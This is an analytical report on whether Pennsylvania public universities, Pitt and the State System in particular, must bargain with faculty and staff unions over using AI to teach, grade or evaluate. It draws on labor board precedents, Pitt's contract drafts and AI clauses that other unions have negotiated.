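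The Midland dispute also reached the state Supreme Court in a separate case between the district and its union, *Midland Bor. School D. v. Educ. Ass'n* (1992), with an opinion by Chief Justice Nix. The 1989 decision is the one a labor board examiner cited in 2024 for the duty to bargain.

That examiner ruled against the State System in *State College and University Professional Association, PSEA/NEA v. State System of Higher Education*, a Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board case about a reorganization at East Stroudsburg University. A staff employee there had coached and advised about 400 students who had not chosen a major. The examiner found that the university acted unlawfully when it gave most of that work to faculty, who belong to APSCUF's unit, without bargaining with the staff union.

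Under the rules the examiner applied, an employer can break the law by moving even a small amount of union work, whether or not anyone loses a job or pay. Where two groups share the work, the union must show that its members regularly did an identifiable part of it. The Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board has since issued a final order in the case, but it is unclear whether the board upheld the examiner.

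The universities' best precedent comes from the Abington Heights School District, near Scranton. The district paid a local college to teach some of its high school seniors, who earned high school credit in subjects that its own teachers also taught. The labor board found that the district had unlawfully transferred work, but the Commonwealth Court reversed that finding in *Abington Heights School District v. Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board* (Judge McCullough, 2022). The court held that the district had made a choice about its curriculum, and that its teachers had not shown they had ever taught this kind of college course.

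The decision has limits as a precedent for AI. It relied heavily on a statute that lets school districts make agreements with colleges "notwithstanding any other provision of law to the contrary", which has no known equivalent for AI instructors. The opinion is also unreported, so later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. In *Abington Heights SD v. PLRB, Aplt* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania left the decision standing without ruling on the merits, because the justices decided after hearing argument that they should not have taken the appeal.

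### Does software count as an outsider?

In all these cases, other people took over the work. The East Stroudsburg decision describes the unlawful act as transferring work to "an employe outside the unit", and a chatbot is not an employee. A university could argue that it had bought equipment, like a machine that scores multiple-choice tests, and that section 702 leaves that choice to management.

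But the rule can't depend entirely on the word "employe", because the volunteers at Mars were not employees of the district, and neither are outside contractors. AI also usually comes from a company, so if a university paid Anthropic or OpenAI for software that taught a course, the union could argue that the university had contracted out the teaching. Act 195 defines "person" to include corporations, which helps this argument a little, but that definition doesn't control what "another person" means in APSCUF's contract.

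Roberts' reasoning at Mars suggests a more useful distinction, between using technology to help a professor and using it to replace one. A professor who uses software to format a syllabus is still doing the job. A university that removes the professor but offers the same course for the same credit has mainly changed the cost of providing it. A court could still read "utilization of technology" more literally and side with the university.

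The Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission, a public employer, voted in 2020 to lay off about 500 toll workers as it moved to electronic tolling, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Turnpike to go cashless permanently, laying off 500 toll collectors*. The vote shows that automation can eliminate many public jobs, but it doesn't establish whether the commission had to bargain.

### If AI teaches a section of first-year writing

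Suppose a university assigns a chatbot to teach one section of first-year writing that a part-time instructor taught the year before. The assignments, credits and tuition stay the same.

The union would rely on *Mars* and *Midland* because the university still offers the course, a union member used to teach it, and the university mainly gains by saving money. It would not matter that only one section was involved, since the East Stroudsburg examiner recognized no minimum amount of work. At Pitt, faculty and graduate workers are in separate units. If both groups taught the course, the union representing the instructor who lost the section would have to show that its members regularly taught an identifiable share of its sections.

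The university's best argument would be that it had made a decision about its academic program. In 2003, the Commonwealth Court ruled for the State System in a dispute with APSCUF over a new chemical biotechnology program, holding that curriculum decisions were not subject to bargaining. McCullough cited that ruling in 2022, along with a Massachusetts decision that left colleges in control of the "optimum system for the delivery" of their academic programs. The university could add that an AI section is a new kind of course, in which students work at their own pace, and that no union member has taught one.

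However, it would need to show real differences. When East Stroudsburg replaced "Exploratory Studies" with a program called "Meta Majors", the examiner gave the new name no weight because employees were still doing the same work.

The law on this case is unsettled. The union has the better argument if the university replaces an existing section one for one with AI, mainly to save money. The university's position is much stronger if it adds a substantially different course and nobody loses a section.

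### If faculty must use an AI grader

Suppose the university keeps its writing instructors but requires them all to grade essays with the same AI system. The university's claim is stronger here because it is directing its employees and choosing their tools, and nobody loses a course. It could also argue that common software would make grading more consistent across sections, which is a matter of standards of service.

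The union's answer would depend on what the software does. If the software decides the final grade, the union could say that the university has taken away part of its members' work, and that correcting tests was among the tasks at issue in *Mars*. If the software only suggests a grade for the instructor to check, the union would have to focus on hours, working conditions and the threat of discipline for instructors who refuse to use it.

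The software could increase or reduce instructors' hours. An instructor who spends 15 minutes on each of 120 essays needs 30 hours. If checking the software's work takes 5 minutes per essay, the total falls to 10 hours. If reading every essay in full and correcting the software's comments takes 20 minutes per essay, the total rises to 40 hours. The labor board would need evidence from actual classes before it could weigh the effect on instructors.

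Even clear evidence that AI increases faculty workloads might not be enough to require bargaining. In 1983, the state Supreme Court held that the size of social workers' caseloads was a managerial matter because it vitally affected the agency's policy, as Craig noted in the Midland decision. A university could rely on that ruling if it used AI grading to justify larger classes.

No known Pennsylvania decision addresses required grading software. Under existing rulings, the university could probably require a tool that leaves the final grade to the instructor, but it might have to bargain over effects such as training time, extra hours and who is responsible for a wrong grade. If the software makes the final decision, the case is closer to that of the AI-taught section, and the outcome is harder to predict.

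### If AI summaries of student surveys feed a renewal decision

In a third case, software condenses three years of student comments into one page, which a dean reads before deciding whether to renew a professor's appointment. Todd's 2020 opinion gives more guidance on this case than on teaching or grading.

The university could argue that the summary, like the background checks, is a way to gather information for a decision that belongs to management. The dean could already have read the original comments, and section 702 lists the selection of personnel as a managerial matter.

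The union could reply that a summary is more than information-gathering, because the software selects which complaints to include and affects how serious they sound. A misleading summary could lead to a professor losing a job, while saving a dean a few hours of reading matters far less to the public than protecting children. The union could also use the footnote on impact bargaining to seek access to the summary and the original comments, limits on who else may see them, and a deadline for deleting them. It could reasonably add a right to respond before the dean decides, though Todd's examples don't include one.

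It is fairly settled that an employer has a good claim to gather relevant information without bargaining over whether to do so, and that the contract's job protections still apply to how it uses that information. It is less clear when a summary becomes an evaluation. If the software gave each professor a score and the dean nearly always followed it, the university would struggle to argue that it was only gathering information.

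The existing contracts may matter more than Act 195. If a State System university replaced one of the three evaluations its faculty contract requires with an AI summary, APSCUF could file a grievance without first proving that the law required bargaining over AI.

### When a university does not have to bargain

A university with no duty to bargain over a use of AI may still choose to. Todd confirmed that public employers can voluntarily negotiate over managerial subjects, and a union may persuade one to do so by conceding something else. The union can also insist on meeting to discuss the policy, because refusing to meet and discuss is an unfair practice under Act 195.

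A university that has agreed to limit AI in a contract can't ignore the limit by arguing that it never had to agree. Section 903 of the act requires binding arbitration of disputes over what a contract means. A court has already found that the State System broke its contract with APSCUF by cutting faculty without discussing the cuts first, TribLive reported. The cuts followed a new target for the ratio of students to faculty, and the union said 113 faculty had received layoff letters.

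APSCUF was less successful in the 2003 biotechnology case. An arbitrator had ruled that a university should not have started the program without the approval of a joint "meet and discuss" committee. The Commonwealth Court overturned the award, partly because the contract did not give the committee that authority. A union that wants to keep AI from teaching courses should therefore put the prohibition in the contract instead of relying on a committee's understanding with management.

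The status quo rule protects only mandatory subjects, so a voluntary clause limiting AI on a managerial subject might also lapse when the contract expires, unless the parties extend the contract.

Contract language can also work against a union. A broad management rights article, such as the one Pitt proposed to its staff, could allow a university to argue that the union had already agreed to let it reassign work. In *Mars*, Pomeroy noted that the district's management rights clause did not support that argument.

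### What the labor board can order

If a university refuses to bargain over a mandatory subject, the union can file an unfair practice charge with the labor board. The board can order the university to stop, undo the change and reinstate employees with back pay. At Midland, it ordered the district to cancel its agreement with the neighboring schools and bring back the furloughed teachers. At East Stroudsburg, the examiner ordered the university to return the advising work to the staff union's members and compensate anyone who had lost money, with 6% annual interest.

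A similar order over an AI-taught writing section would return the section to a person and compensate the instructor who lost it. If the instructor would have earned $5,000 and the decision took 16 months, the university would owe $5,400 with simple interest, too little to deter it much. The order to return the work would matter more, especially if the university had replaced dozens of sections and reorganized its budget around the savings.

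The East Stroudsburg case took about 16 months to get from the union's charge to the examiner's decision, and appeals can add years. The Abington Heights teachers filed their charge in September 2019, and the state Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal in October 2023, more than three years after the first seniors in the program would have graduated. If an unfair practice arises during the mediation and fact-finding that follow a bargaining deadlock, the board can ask a court for a temporary order, which could stop an AI program sooner.

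The remedy for refusing to meet and discuss would probably be weaker. The board could order the university to meet, but under Act 195 the university would still make the final decision on the policy.

### When faculty may strike

Most public employees in Pennsylvania may strike, but only after they complete the procedures in Act 195:

1. If the two sides have no agreement within 21 days after negotiations begin, they must call in state mediators.
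2. If mediation doesn't produce an agreement within 20 days, the labor board may appoint a fact-finding panel of one or three members.
3. The panel has up to 40 days to send both sides its findings and recommendations.
4. Each side has 10 days to accept or reject them. If they don't accept, the panel publishes its recommendations and each side gets one more chance.

A strike during this process is illegal. Once the process is exhausted, a court can stop a strike only if it creates "a clear and present danger or threat" to the public's health, safety or welfare. Quimbee's *Jersey Shore Area School District v. Jersey Shore Education Association*, a summary of a 1988 state Supreme Court case, describes one harm at issue in a school strike, the possible loss of state subsidies if a district could not provide 180 days of instruction. A university might argue that a long strike would keep students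 from finishing their degrees.

Strikers receive no pay from their employer. The law treats public employees who refuse to cross another group's picket line as striking illegally, unless they are in a lawful strike of their own. Pitt's staff could therefore be striking illegally if they stayed home to support a faculty strike, even though the same national union represents both groups. Anyone who defies a court order to return to work risks a fine, jail or dismissal.

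The act's definition of "strike" also includes refusing to perform some duties to force a change in working conditions. If instructors jointly refused to use a required AI grader while continuing to teach, the university could call that a strike.

A strike over AI might also let the university impose its own terms. LexPlug's *Philadelphia Housing Authority v. Pennsylvania Labor Relations Board* summarizes a 1993 ruling that a public employer may not impose its final offer at an impasse if its employees have not gone on strike. A union that kept working could therefore hold the university to the existing terms on any mandatory subject, even through a long deadlock.

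APSCUF first used its right to strike in October 2016, when faculty at the 14 universities then in the State System walked out for three days. Their contract had expired more than 15 months earlier, on June 30, 2015. The parties ratified a new contract in December 2016. According to Todd's opinion, it was retroactive to July 2015 and effective through June 2018. The quick settlement suggests that the strike put pressure on the State System, though both sides had to make concessions to reach it.

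In May 2026, nearly ten years after the strike, the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2026) ruled on a dispute over a poster that identified "strikebreakers" at California University of Pennsylvania, now part of PennWest. A labor board examiner had found that the university broke the law by telling APSCUF to take down the poster and then investigating the local union president. The court affirmed part of the outcome and reversed part.

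Pitt's faculty may be able to strike sooner than APSCUF because their contract has already passed its end date. If no extension or other agreement prohibits a strike, they could legally strike after mediation and any fact-finding.

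## What has Pitt already agreed with its staff on technology?

Pitt and its staff union have tentatively agreed on an article about technology, but the article doesn't settle whether the university must bargain over AI. Titled "Impact of Technology", it protects employees' personal information. It most likely also entitles the union to 60 days' written notice before Pitt decides to introduce technology that could affect union members' work, but it doesn't let the union stop a new system. If a new system takes over an employee's work, what happens to that employee depends mainly on other articles. Two of the most important, on management rights and layoffs, were still unsettled on November 24, 2026.

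### How the technology article took shape

Pitt and its staff union first discussed technology on March 13, 2025, and discussed it at four more sessions before agreeing on October 15, according to the University of Pittsburgh's log of the talks. The earliest known wording is in the University of Pittsburgh's *Impact of Technology (Staff)* (2025), an August 20 response to the union's July 15 proposal. The response had three clauses, on data, discipline and notice.

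Pitt's drafts show edits on top of earlier wording, so it isn't always clear which words a draft kept. The clause numbering and the next draft's wording usually help.

| Clause | August 20 draft | Pitt's September 11 edits | Pitt's October 15 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Pitt may not share "data" with outsiders unless the law requires it or the employee consents | Limits this to "personal information" | Keeps Pitt's narrower wording |
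| Discipline | Pitt may not discipline anyone using "data collection methods" it had not disclosed | Changes the phrase to "surveillance" | Apparently removes the clause |
| Notice | Pitt must give the union 60 days' written notice before deciding on technology that could affect its members' work | Apparently removes the clause | Has a notice clause, probably with the 60 days |

Pitt's seemingly small changes in the September version of *Impact of Technology (Staff)* could matter. A record of how many students an employee helps each day is data about her work, but Pitt could argue that it isn't personal information and give it to a software company. Pitt could also deny that using software to time her email replies is surveillance, even though the software collects data.

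Both sides presented new versions on September 25. A University of Pittsburgh draft from that day again listed notice as the third clause. In Pitt's October 15 draft of *Impact of Technology (Staff)*, notice was the second clause, which suggests that the discipline clause above it was removed. If so, the union accepted narrower wording on surveillance and then lost the clause. Staff would still have the separate article on discipline and discharge, but the technology article would no longer expressly bar Pitt from using undisclosed monitoring against them.

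How much of the notice clause remained is less certain. A clause headed "Notice" would make little sense without a duty to give notice, so the 60-day notice period was probably kept. No signed version of the article is known to be public.

The article's usefulness also depends on its wording about meeting with the union. In one sentence of the October draft, both sides acknowledge that technological changes "are subject to the meet and discuss obligation", the weaker duty, which leaves the final decision to Pitt. If that sentence stayed, Pitt could argue that the union had agreed to treat every such change as managerial policy. In the next sentence, Pitt promises only to follow its legal duty to meet and discuss "as applicable".

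The two sentences overlap, so the second may have replaced the first. If so, the union could still argue that Pitt must bargain when software takes over its members' work.

None of the known drafts mentions AI. The phrase "technological changes" is broad enough to include a chatbot and should remain useful as products change, but it leaves unclear how an arbitrator should treat software that does a person's job. The staff union apparently wanted more, since in September 2026, eleven months after the tentative agreement, Franklin listed it among the unions seeking AI protections.

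### Using employees' work to train AI

The University of Pittsburgh's *Intellectual Property (Staff)* (2026), a draft dated April 2, does mention AI by name. It would bar Pitt from using employees' copyrightable scholarly work or course materials to develop or train AI systems without their express written permission. Pitt would also lose its license to use a laid-off employee's course materials, except syllabi. Together, these clauses could make it harder for Pitt to lay off someone who teaches and then build an automated course from her lectures.

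The parties tentatively agreed on intellectual property twelve days later, but it is unclear whether either clause survived. The draft also shows an edit to the phrase "except as modified in this Article" after a statement that Pitt's existing policy governs intellectual property. If Pitt was deleting the phrase, it was probably rejecting changes to that policy, including the AI clause.

Even if the AI clause survived, it would cover only some kinds of work. Much of what staff write is emails to students, internal guides and answers to common questions. This writing is useful for training a chatbot, but it may not count as scholarly work or course materials.

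### What Pitt wants to keep under management rights

The University of Pittsburgh's *Management Rights* package proposal (2026), dated May 21, would reserve control over "utilization of technology" to the university, along with the number of staff, their duties and the criteria for evaluating their performance. Pitt would still have to meet and discuss policies that affect working conditions and, "if applicable", bargain over their impact.

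Pitt would also keep sole authority over academic matters, including class size, grading practices, the "modality of instruction" and "who does the teaching". The staff contract covers these matters because some staff teach. The union's proposal on teaching was still under discussion in November. If Pitt replaced a staff member's class with an AI course, it could rely on its authority over both how classes are taught and who teaches them.

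The union could file a grievance over Pitt's use of these rights only if Pitt violated an "express written provision" of the contract. Past practice would not count, so an employee who had always handled certain student questions could not rely on that history alone to keep the work. The union could enforce the notice clause in the technology article because it is an express provision.

The proposal is ambiguous about impact bargaining. It provides for impact bargaining where applicable, but a later paragraph excludes management rights from bargaining unless Pitt breaks an express provision. The union could argue that the earlier commitment is itself an express provision, but it would be safer for the contract to state that bargaining over the effects of new technology remains available.

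The proposal's main protection is that Pitt would have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before subcontracting current bargaining unit work. Talks would have to end within 60 calendar days. This limit favors Pitt, which otherwise could not impose its final offer on a union that had not gone on strike. If the union accepts the limit, Pitt could argue that it may subcontract the work on the 61st day even without an agreement.

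Pitt also wants the union to accept that students, faculty, supervisors and others at the university may do bargaining unit work without violating the contract. That list doesn't include software, but Pitt could let a chatbot answer most questions and have student workers handle some of the rest.

Pitt's May 2026 proposal is almost identical to the one it presented in September 2025. Pitt made further proposals on management rights on September 22 and November 16, 2026, but it is unclear whether either changed the wording on technology or teaching. The union's November 24 package included its own terms on management rights, layoffs and bargaining unit work, so the union had not accepted Pitt's terms.

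### What happened at the help desk

Pitt outsourced its technology help desk before a union contract was in place. On July 22, 2025, a union representative emailed help desk employees that Pitt would terminate them within a week. Pitt laid off 13 people and moved their work to a company called Logicalis, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt Digital terminates Technology Help Desk employees, outsources labor to Logicalis*. Six days after the email, Pitt and the union held a scheduled bargaining session that covered bargaining unit work.

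Logicalis had taken over the work gradually, first answering calls in the evenings, overnight and on weekends. A former employee told The Pitt News that managers had assured the staff their jobs would not be outsourced. Pitt's technology department said the company could adjust staffing as demand rose and fell during the year, which helps a service that gets many calls when students move in.

People, not AI, took over this work, but a university could introduce a chatbot in the same way. It could start with after-hours questions, when no employee is available, and later extend the service into the working day. By the time anyone lost a job, Pitt could call the chatbot an established service, so a union would want notice when the after-hours service starts.

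Under terms Pitt has since offered, the help desk employees would have had about nine weeks' notice instead of one. Their union would have had up to 60 days to bargain, though Pitt could still have outsourced the work afterward.

### How Pitt could lay off staff or cut their hours

Pitt's layoff drafts list five reasons for a layoff: a genuine financial emergency, the closing of a unit or campus, lack of work, loss of outside funding for certain jobs, and "position elimination". Most layoffs eliminate a position, so the last reason nearly makes the others unnecessary. Pitt could cite it without having to prove that it was short of money or that the work had disappeared.

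The union first tried to make layoffs slow and predictable. Its wording in the January 13 draft of the University of Pittsburgh's *Layoff (Staff)* (2026) would have required Pitt to give six months' notice, lay off the newest employees in a job classification first, and let qualified senior employees take the jobs of junior colleagues. Pitt rejected all three proposals.

In a University of Pittsburgh draft from January 29, Pitt could lay off staff "only" for the listed reasons. The word "only" was also gone by March, which gives Pitt some room to argue that the list is not complete.

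The two sides then moved closer on notice across Pitt's *Layoff (Staff)* drafts from March 3 (morning and afternoon), April 14, May 5 and June 12.

| Draft in 2026 | Union's figure | Pitt's offer |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Six months | As soon as practicable |
| March 3, morning | Five months | 28 calendar days, if possible |
| March 3, afternoon | 90 days | 30 calendar days, if possible |
| April 14 | 90 days | 45 calendar days |
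| May 5 | 90 days | 45 business days |
| June 12 | No competing figure | 45 business days |

Forty-five business days is nine weeks, more than twice Pitt's first fixed offer. No competing figure appears in June, which suggests that the union had accepted the 45 days, though either side could have reopened the number in its later packages.

Pitt and the staff union remained further apart on whom to lay off. Under the June draft, Pitt would weigh operational needs, qualifications, experience, performance evaluations and seniority at its "sole discretion". Seniority would decide only if Pitt judged everything else equal. If Pitt used AI to help write the evaluations, the software could influence who lost a job, although the separate article on performance evaluation might limit that.

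The University of Pittsburgh's *Work Effort Changes (Staff)* (2026), a July 23 draft, would also let Pitt cut an employee's hours without laying her off or getting her consent. Pitt would have to give 30 days' notice, and its reasons could be ones "including but not limited to" those listed. The union could file a grievance only on the basis that Pitt's stated reason was untrue, not that a true reason was too weak to justify the cut.

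### A chatbot takes over half of an adviser's work

Suppose a full-time academic adviser at Pitt earns $52,000 a year, or $1,000 a week. She spends half her time answering routine questions about degree requirements and registration, and Pitt wants a chatbot to answer them instead. The table assumes that she has finished her probationary period and that the final contract matches the most recent known drafts, including the 60-day notice clause.

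| Step | Article and status | What the adviser receives | What the union can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt considers the chatbot | Impact of Technology, tentatively agreed | Nothing directly, because notice goes to the union | Missing or late notice |
| Pitt buys it from a company | Management rights, open | Nothing directly | Whether this is subcontracting, which would require bargaining |
| Pitt changes her job description | Positions, tentatively agreed | Apparently 30 days' notice, when practicable | Whether the change reasonably relates to a demonstrated need |
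| Pitt cuts her to half-time | Work effort changes, open | 30 days' notice, then $500 a week | Only whether the stated reason is untrue |
| Pitt eliminates her job instead | Layoffs, open | 45 business days' notice and limited recall rights | Whether Pitt had a listed reason and followed the procedure |

The first step gives the union its best chance to influence the plan, because notice must come 60 days before Pitt decides to implement the technology, not 60 days before launch. The union could ask how often the chatbot gives wrong answers and whether advisers would lose hours. Pitt might avoid giving notice of a small pilot by claiming it had not yet considered full implementation. The union could reply that a pilot is already a technological change that could affect advisers' work. If an arbitrator agreed, the remedy would be uncertain because the notice clause sets no penalty.

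At the second step, the union would argue that a company now does work the adviser used to do, much as Logicalis took over the help desk. Pitt would say it had bought a tool. The union's argument would be weaker if Pitt built the chatbot itself, which its agreement with Amazon allows, because no outside company would be answering students under a service contract.

The third step may be good for the adviser. Pitt could keep her full-time to check the chatbot's answers and spend more time with students who are failing courses or changing majors. Under the University of Pittsburgh's *Positions (Staff)* (2026), which the parties tentatively agreed to on January 13, she could ask for an updated job description, and her supervisor would have to meet with her within 30 business days.

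The University of Pittsburgh's *Facilities and Support* (2025), another tentatively agreed article, would probably also entitle her to training on the new system. It is less clear whether the added responsibility would bring more pay. The University of Pittsburgh's *Job Changes (Staff)* (2026), a March draft of an article not yet agreed, lists promotion as one way a job may change without a new posting.

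If Pitt has no other work for her, it could cut her to half-time about three months after it first notified the union, probably citing lack of work. The union would have little to contest if the chatbot did answer half her questions, because the reason would be true even though Pitt caused the shortage by installing the chatbot. If students still came to her because the chatbot's answers were poor, the union could use her appointment records to show that she still had the work.

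The union had proposed much stronger protection against such a cut. Pitt would have had to give 45 business days' notice and cut the hours of the most junior qualified employee first. Because the adviser would lose more than 30% of her hours, she could have chosen a layoff instead. She would also have had first claim on extra hours before Pitt filled an opening in her department. Pitt's July draft removed all these terms and left her a guaranteed interview if she applied for another job in the bargaining unit and met its requirements.

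If the chatbot took over half the work of two advisers, Pitt might prefer to combine the remaining work into one full-time job and lay off the other adviser. That adviser would earn $9,000 during the notice period, compared with $26,000 under the union's original six-month proposal. The parties were still negotiating severance pay, and Pitt made a counterproposal on it on November 24.

She could also ask Pitt to set up an automatic reply on her work account that gives students her personal email address for six months. This would be a courtesy to students who knew her, but it could leave a laid-off adviser answering their questions for free.

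If the chatbot fails a year later and Pitt needs full-time advisers again, the drafts would, oddly, give laid-off advisers a stronger claim to the work than advisers cut to half-time. In June, as part of a package, Pitt offered laid-off employees recall for what appears to be 15 months if the same job or a lower-level one opened in their department. An adviser cut to half-time would have no similar right to her old hours, and Pitt could hire someone else to cover them. The union could fix this by restoring its clause on first claim to extra hours.

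### What the staff drafts suggest about the faculty talks

The staff agreement suggests that Pitt may accept a duty to tell a union about new technology in advance. The faculty union could reasonably ask for at least the same notice, though the staff agreement doesn't bind Pitt in its faculty talks because the faculty have their own bargaining unit and contract.

A ban on AI teachers would restrict Pitt much more than a requirement to give notice. Pitt agreed to give notice in the staff technology article while still trying to reserve decisions about technology and teaching for management, so that agreement is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on use. Pitt may also insist on trading concessions across subjects. In April 2024, it required the faculty union to accept an entire package or none of it (University of Pittsburgh, 2024).

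The faculty have some advantages that the staff don't. Their 2024 contract gives many teachers outside the tenure system a presumption of renewal, and Pitt has publicly recognized professors' authority over AI in their own courses. Pitt's proposal to the staff union reserves grading practices and teaching methods to management, but it includes a statement that it does not restrict the established role of shared governance. Pitt may therefore be more willing to let professors control these matters than to give the staff union a say in them.

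Faculty would probably also need a different notice period. If Pitt gave 60 days' notice of a new grading system on May 15, the period would end on July 14, when many professors are away from campus. A deadline tied to the academic calendar, such as notice by March 1 for a system starting in the fall, would give faculty time to test the software on real assignments before Pitt decided whether to use it.

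## What have other unions won, and how would their clauses work?

Pitt's faculty union could adapt AI clauses that other unions have already won. Some universities have agreed to terms that go further than the notice in Pitt's staff drafts, although most agreements still let management decide whether to use AI. AFT's toolkit reproduces many of the clauses. *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*, published in NEA News by the National Education Association, another large educators' union, reports several more. The table gives an example of each kind of clause.

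| What the clause does | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a human instructor of record | City University of New York: every course's instructor must hold a staff title | Agreed |
| Bars layoffs caused by AI | Eastern Illinois University: no layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI | Agreed |
| Limits AI performance evaluation | St. Paul, Minnesota, schools: no adverse evaluation "solely on the basis of" AI-generated data | Agreed |
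| Bars AI performance evaluation | Miami University in Ohio: no evaluating faculty with generative AI | Rejected twice |
| Lets employees refuse AI tools | University of Michigan librarians: AI use is "at the discretion of the Employees" | Agreed |
| Protects course materials | A faculty union's 2024 draft: no using members' materials "to train AI" | Proposed |
| Requires notice | Yale University: 90 days before technology that could substantially alter work | Agreed |
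| Allows audits of AI systems | AFT's template for its local unions | Model language |
| Sets up a joint committee | Oregon State University: at least six members, half from each side | Agreed |

Unions have most often won committees to discuss AI. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding*, from the National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining, identified negotiated AI terms at five four-year institutions: Miami, Michigan, Oregon State, Brown and the City University of New York (CUNY). All five agreements refer AI questions to meetings between union and management. Only the Michigan and CUNY agreements also put a firm limit on the employer.

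No known arbitration ruling has interpreted any of these AI clauses. How they would work has to be judged from their wording.

### A human instructor for every course

The City University of New York (CUNY) has the clearest agreed rule on who teaches. Its 2023–27 agreement with the Professional Staff Congress, the union of its faculty and professional staff, requires every course's instructor of record to hold an Instructional Staff title, a category that includes the faculty. The rule applies "regardless of modality", so it covers online as well as classroom courses. The agreement defines the instructor of record as the "individual appointed to teach a course".

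The clause doesn't mention AI or humans, but it prevents CUNY from replacing faculty with a chatbot because a chatbot can't hold a job title. It also prevents CUNY from replacing faculty with some other people. For example, CUNY could not buy a finished online course and let the vendor's employees run it, unless it appointed someone with the right title to teach it. To enforce the clause, the union needs only a list of courses and a list of appointments, and doesn't have to prove why CUNY acted as it did.

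The clause's weakness is that it sets no minimum amount of teaching and no maximum number of students. CUNY could appoint one professor to six sections run by AI and still comply with its wording. The union could argue that someone who only signs the grade sheet doesn't "teach" the course. That argument should succeed if the professor never met the students, but it would be much harder to win if she held a weekly discussion while software did the explaining and marking.

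James Davis, the union's president, told NEA News that his team had two goals. It achieved the first, "a commitment to human instruction for every single class". The union could not get CUNY to agree to the second, which was to protect members who work outside classrooms, so academic advisers, for example, have no equivalent protection. Davis said he thought administrators wanted to put professional staff out of work, and that the union would return to the subject.

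The agreement also gave an existing joint committee on educational technology new topics to discuss, including AI training, instructional design and the effect of online teaching systems on working conditions.

### What "direct result" means in a layoff clause

Eastern Illinois University and its union, University Professionals of Illinois, signed a memorandum in 2026 that deals directly with jobs. The university assures employees that it will use generative AI "to support Employees' expertise, not replace it". It cannot eliminate union-represented positions through layoffs "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools", and it "should" not reduce anyone's appointment level for the same reason.

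Parts of the memorandum are well drafted. Because it covers existing tools, the university can't avoid it by arguing that it bought the software before signing. The reference to appointment levels would help someone whose job the university wants to cut to half-time, a change that Pitt's staff drafts would allow. But the layoff rule uses "shall" and the rule on appointment levels uses "should", so the university could argue that the rule on appointment levels is only a recommendation. The promise not to replace "expertise" is also vaguer than a promise not to replace people.

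The words "direct result" would probably decide most disputes. Suppose a university introduces an AI grader in January, announces a budget gap in March and lays off two writing instructors in June. The university would say the budget caused the layoffs, and the union would say the university chose those two instructors because software could now do much of their marking. Both could be right, but "direct" favors the university because the budget gap is the more immediate cause.

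Other agreed wording is no easier on the union:

- The St. Paul schools may not eliminate union members as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting generative AI. The union has to show both, so a layoff two years after the software arrived might fall outside the clause.
- Rowan College, in Burlington County, New Jersey, may not reduce the number of union members "based solely upon" its use of AI. Almost any second reason, such as lower enrollment, would defeat a grievance.

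A union could ask for "in whole or in part because of AI" instead. It could also ask for a presumption that AI caused any layoff within, say, a year of the university giving software some of that person's work, unless the university shows another cause. The university has the budget records and knows why it acted, so requiring it to produce the evidence is reasonable. Administrators would object that almost every office will soon use some AI, so the presumption would apply to almost every layoff.

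A different problem is that "replace" may not cover a case where software does a tenth of the work of ten instructors and one of them loses her job, because the software hasn't taken over any one person's job. Rowan's contract covers this better because it bars AI "in all forms" from causing the "replacement, displacement or reduction" of a member's base workload. William Whitfield, the union's president there, said the language protects "individual duties and whole positions". It could still leave a gap for courses that professors teach for extra pay on top of their base load, for which members get only "priority consideration".

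### When the university leaves a post vacant

Layoff clauses give the least protection when a university cuts jobs without laying anyone off. Suppose 20 writing instructors each teach four sections of 20 students, or 1,600 students in all. The university introduces AI grading and, because marking now takes less time, raises each section to 25 students. It then needs only 64 sections instead of 80, and 16 instructors can teach them. The university gets down to 16 by not replacing four instructors who retire.

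| Wording | Who would probably win? |
|---|---|
| CUNY: an instructor with a staff title for every course | The university, because all 64 sections have one |
| Eastern Illinois: no layoffs as a "direct result" of AI | The university, because it laid off nobody |
| St. Paul: no eliminating members as an "immediate and foreseeable result" | The university, because the four chose to retire |
| Rowan: no fewer members "based solely upon" AI | The university, because larger classes were also a cause |
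| The 2024 draft: AI shall not "reduce the size of the bargaining unit" | The union, if it can link AI to the larger classes |
| A limit of 20 students per section | The union, without having to prove why classes grew |

The 2024 wording comes from "Union Proposal E", a draft dated December 20, 2024, from a faculty union the document doesn't name. The proposal would also bar the university from using AI to teach classes or do any of a member's work, including writing a syllabus. It is unclear whether the university accepted any of it.

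The contract at the New Republic, a magazine, prohibits layoffs or pay cuts caused by AI and explicitly bars management from using AI to fill vacant positions. But a manager could still leave a post empty, spread the work among the remaining staff and argue that AI had not "filled" it.

Yale's clerical and technical workers say this is already happening to them. Their union, Local 34 of UNITE HERE, calls it "passive automation", meaning AI takes on more of the work and the employer doesn't replace people who quit or retire. The union's *Artificial University* describes a fundraising employee, Tamera Sternberger, who used to spend weeks drafting and revising appeals to donors. Her managers now produce almost all of that writing with AI, and she mostly handles event logistics. She kept her job, so a ban on layoffs would not have helped her.

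The union's membership fell about 4%, from 4,112 in April 2025 to 3,933 when it published the report. That fits the union's explanation but doesn't establish it, because a university that was only saving money would also leave posts vacant. In a March 2025 union survey, 719 of 2,455 respondents (29%) said their department used AI or automation. A better test would compare how often Yale refilled vacancies in departments that did and didn't use AI heavily.

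### How much does advance notice help?

Yale's workers also have one of the longer notice periods. Under a 2022 agreement on technological change, the university must give 90 days' notice before introducing technology that could substantially alter members' work. Yale released Clarity, its own interface to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in late 2024. According to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026), the union says it never received notice. It has filed a grievance that may go to arbitration.

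Yale says that using AI is voluntary, and it could argue that an optional chatbot doesn't alter anyone's work. The union has evidence against this, including mandatory training sessions and job postings that require AI skills. One employee in the fundraising office said AI had become a "non-negotiable" part of her job by April 2025.

If the union wins, it is unclear what the arbitrator could do about a system already in use for two years. An order to give notice now would achieve little. A notice clause would be stronger if it stated a penalty, such as requiring the university to suspend the system until the 90 days have passed. Yale's unions were still pressing for AI protections in late October 2026 (Glesby, 2026, *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*).

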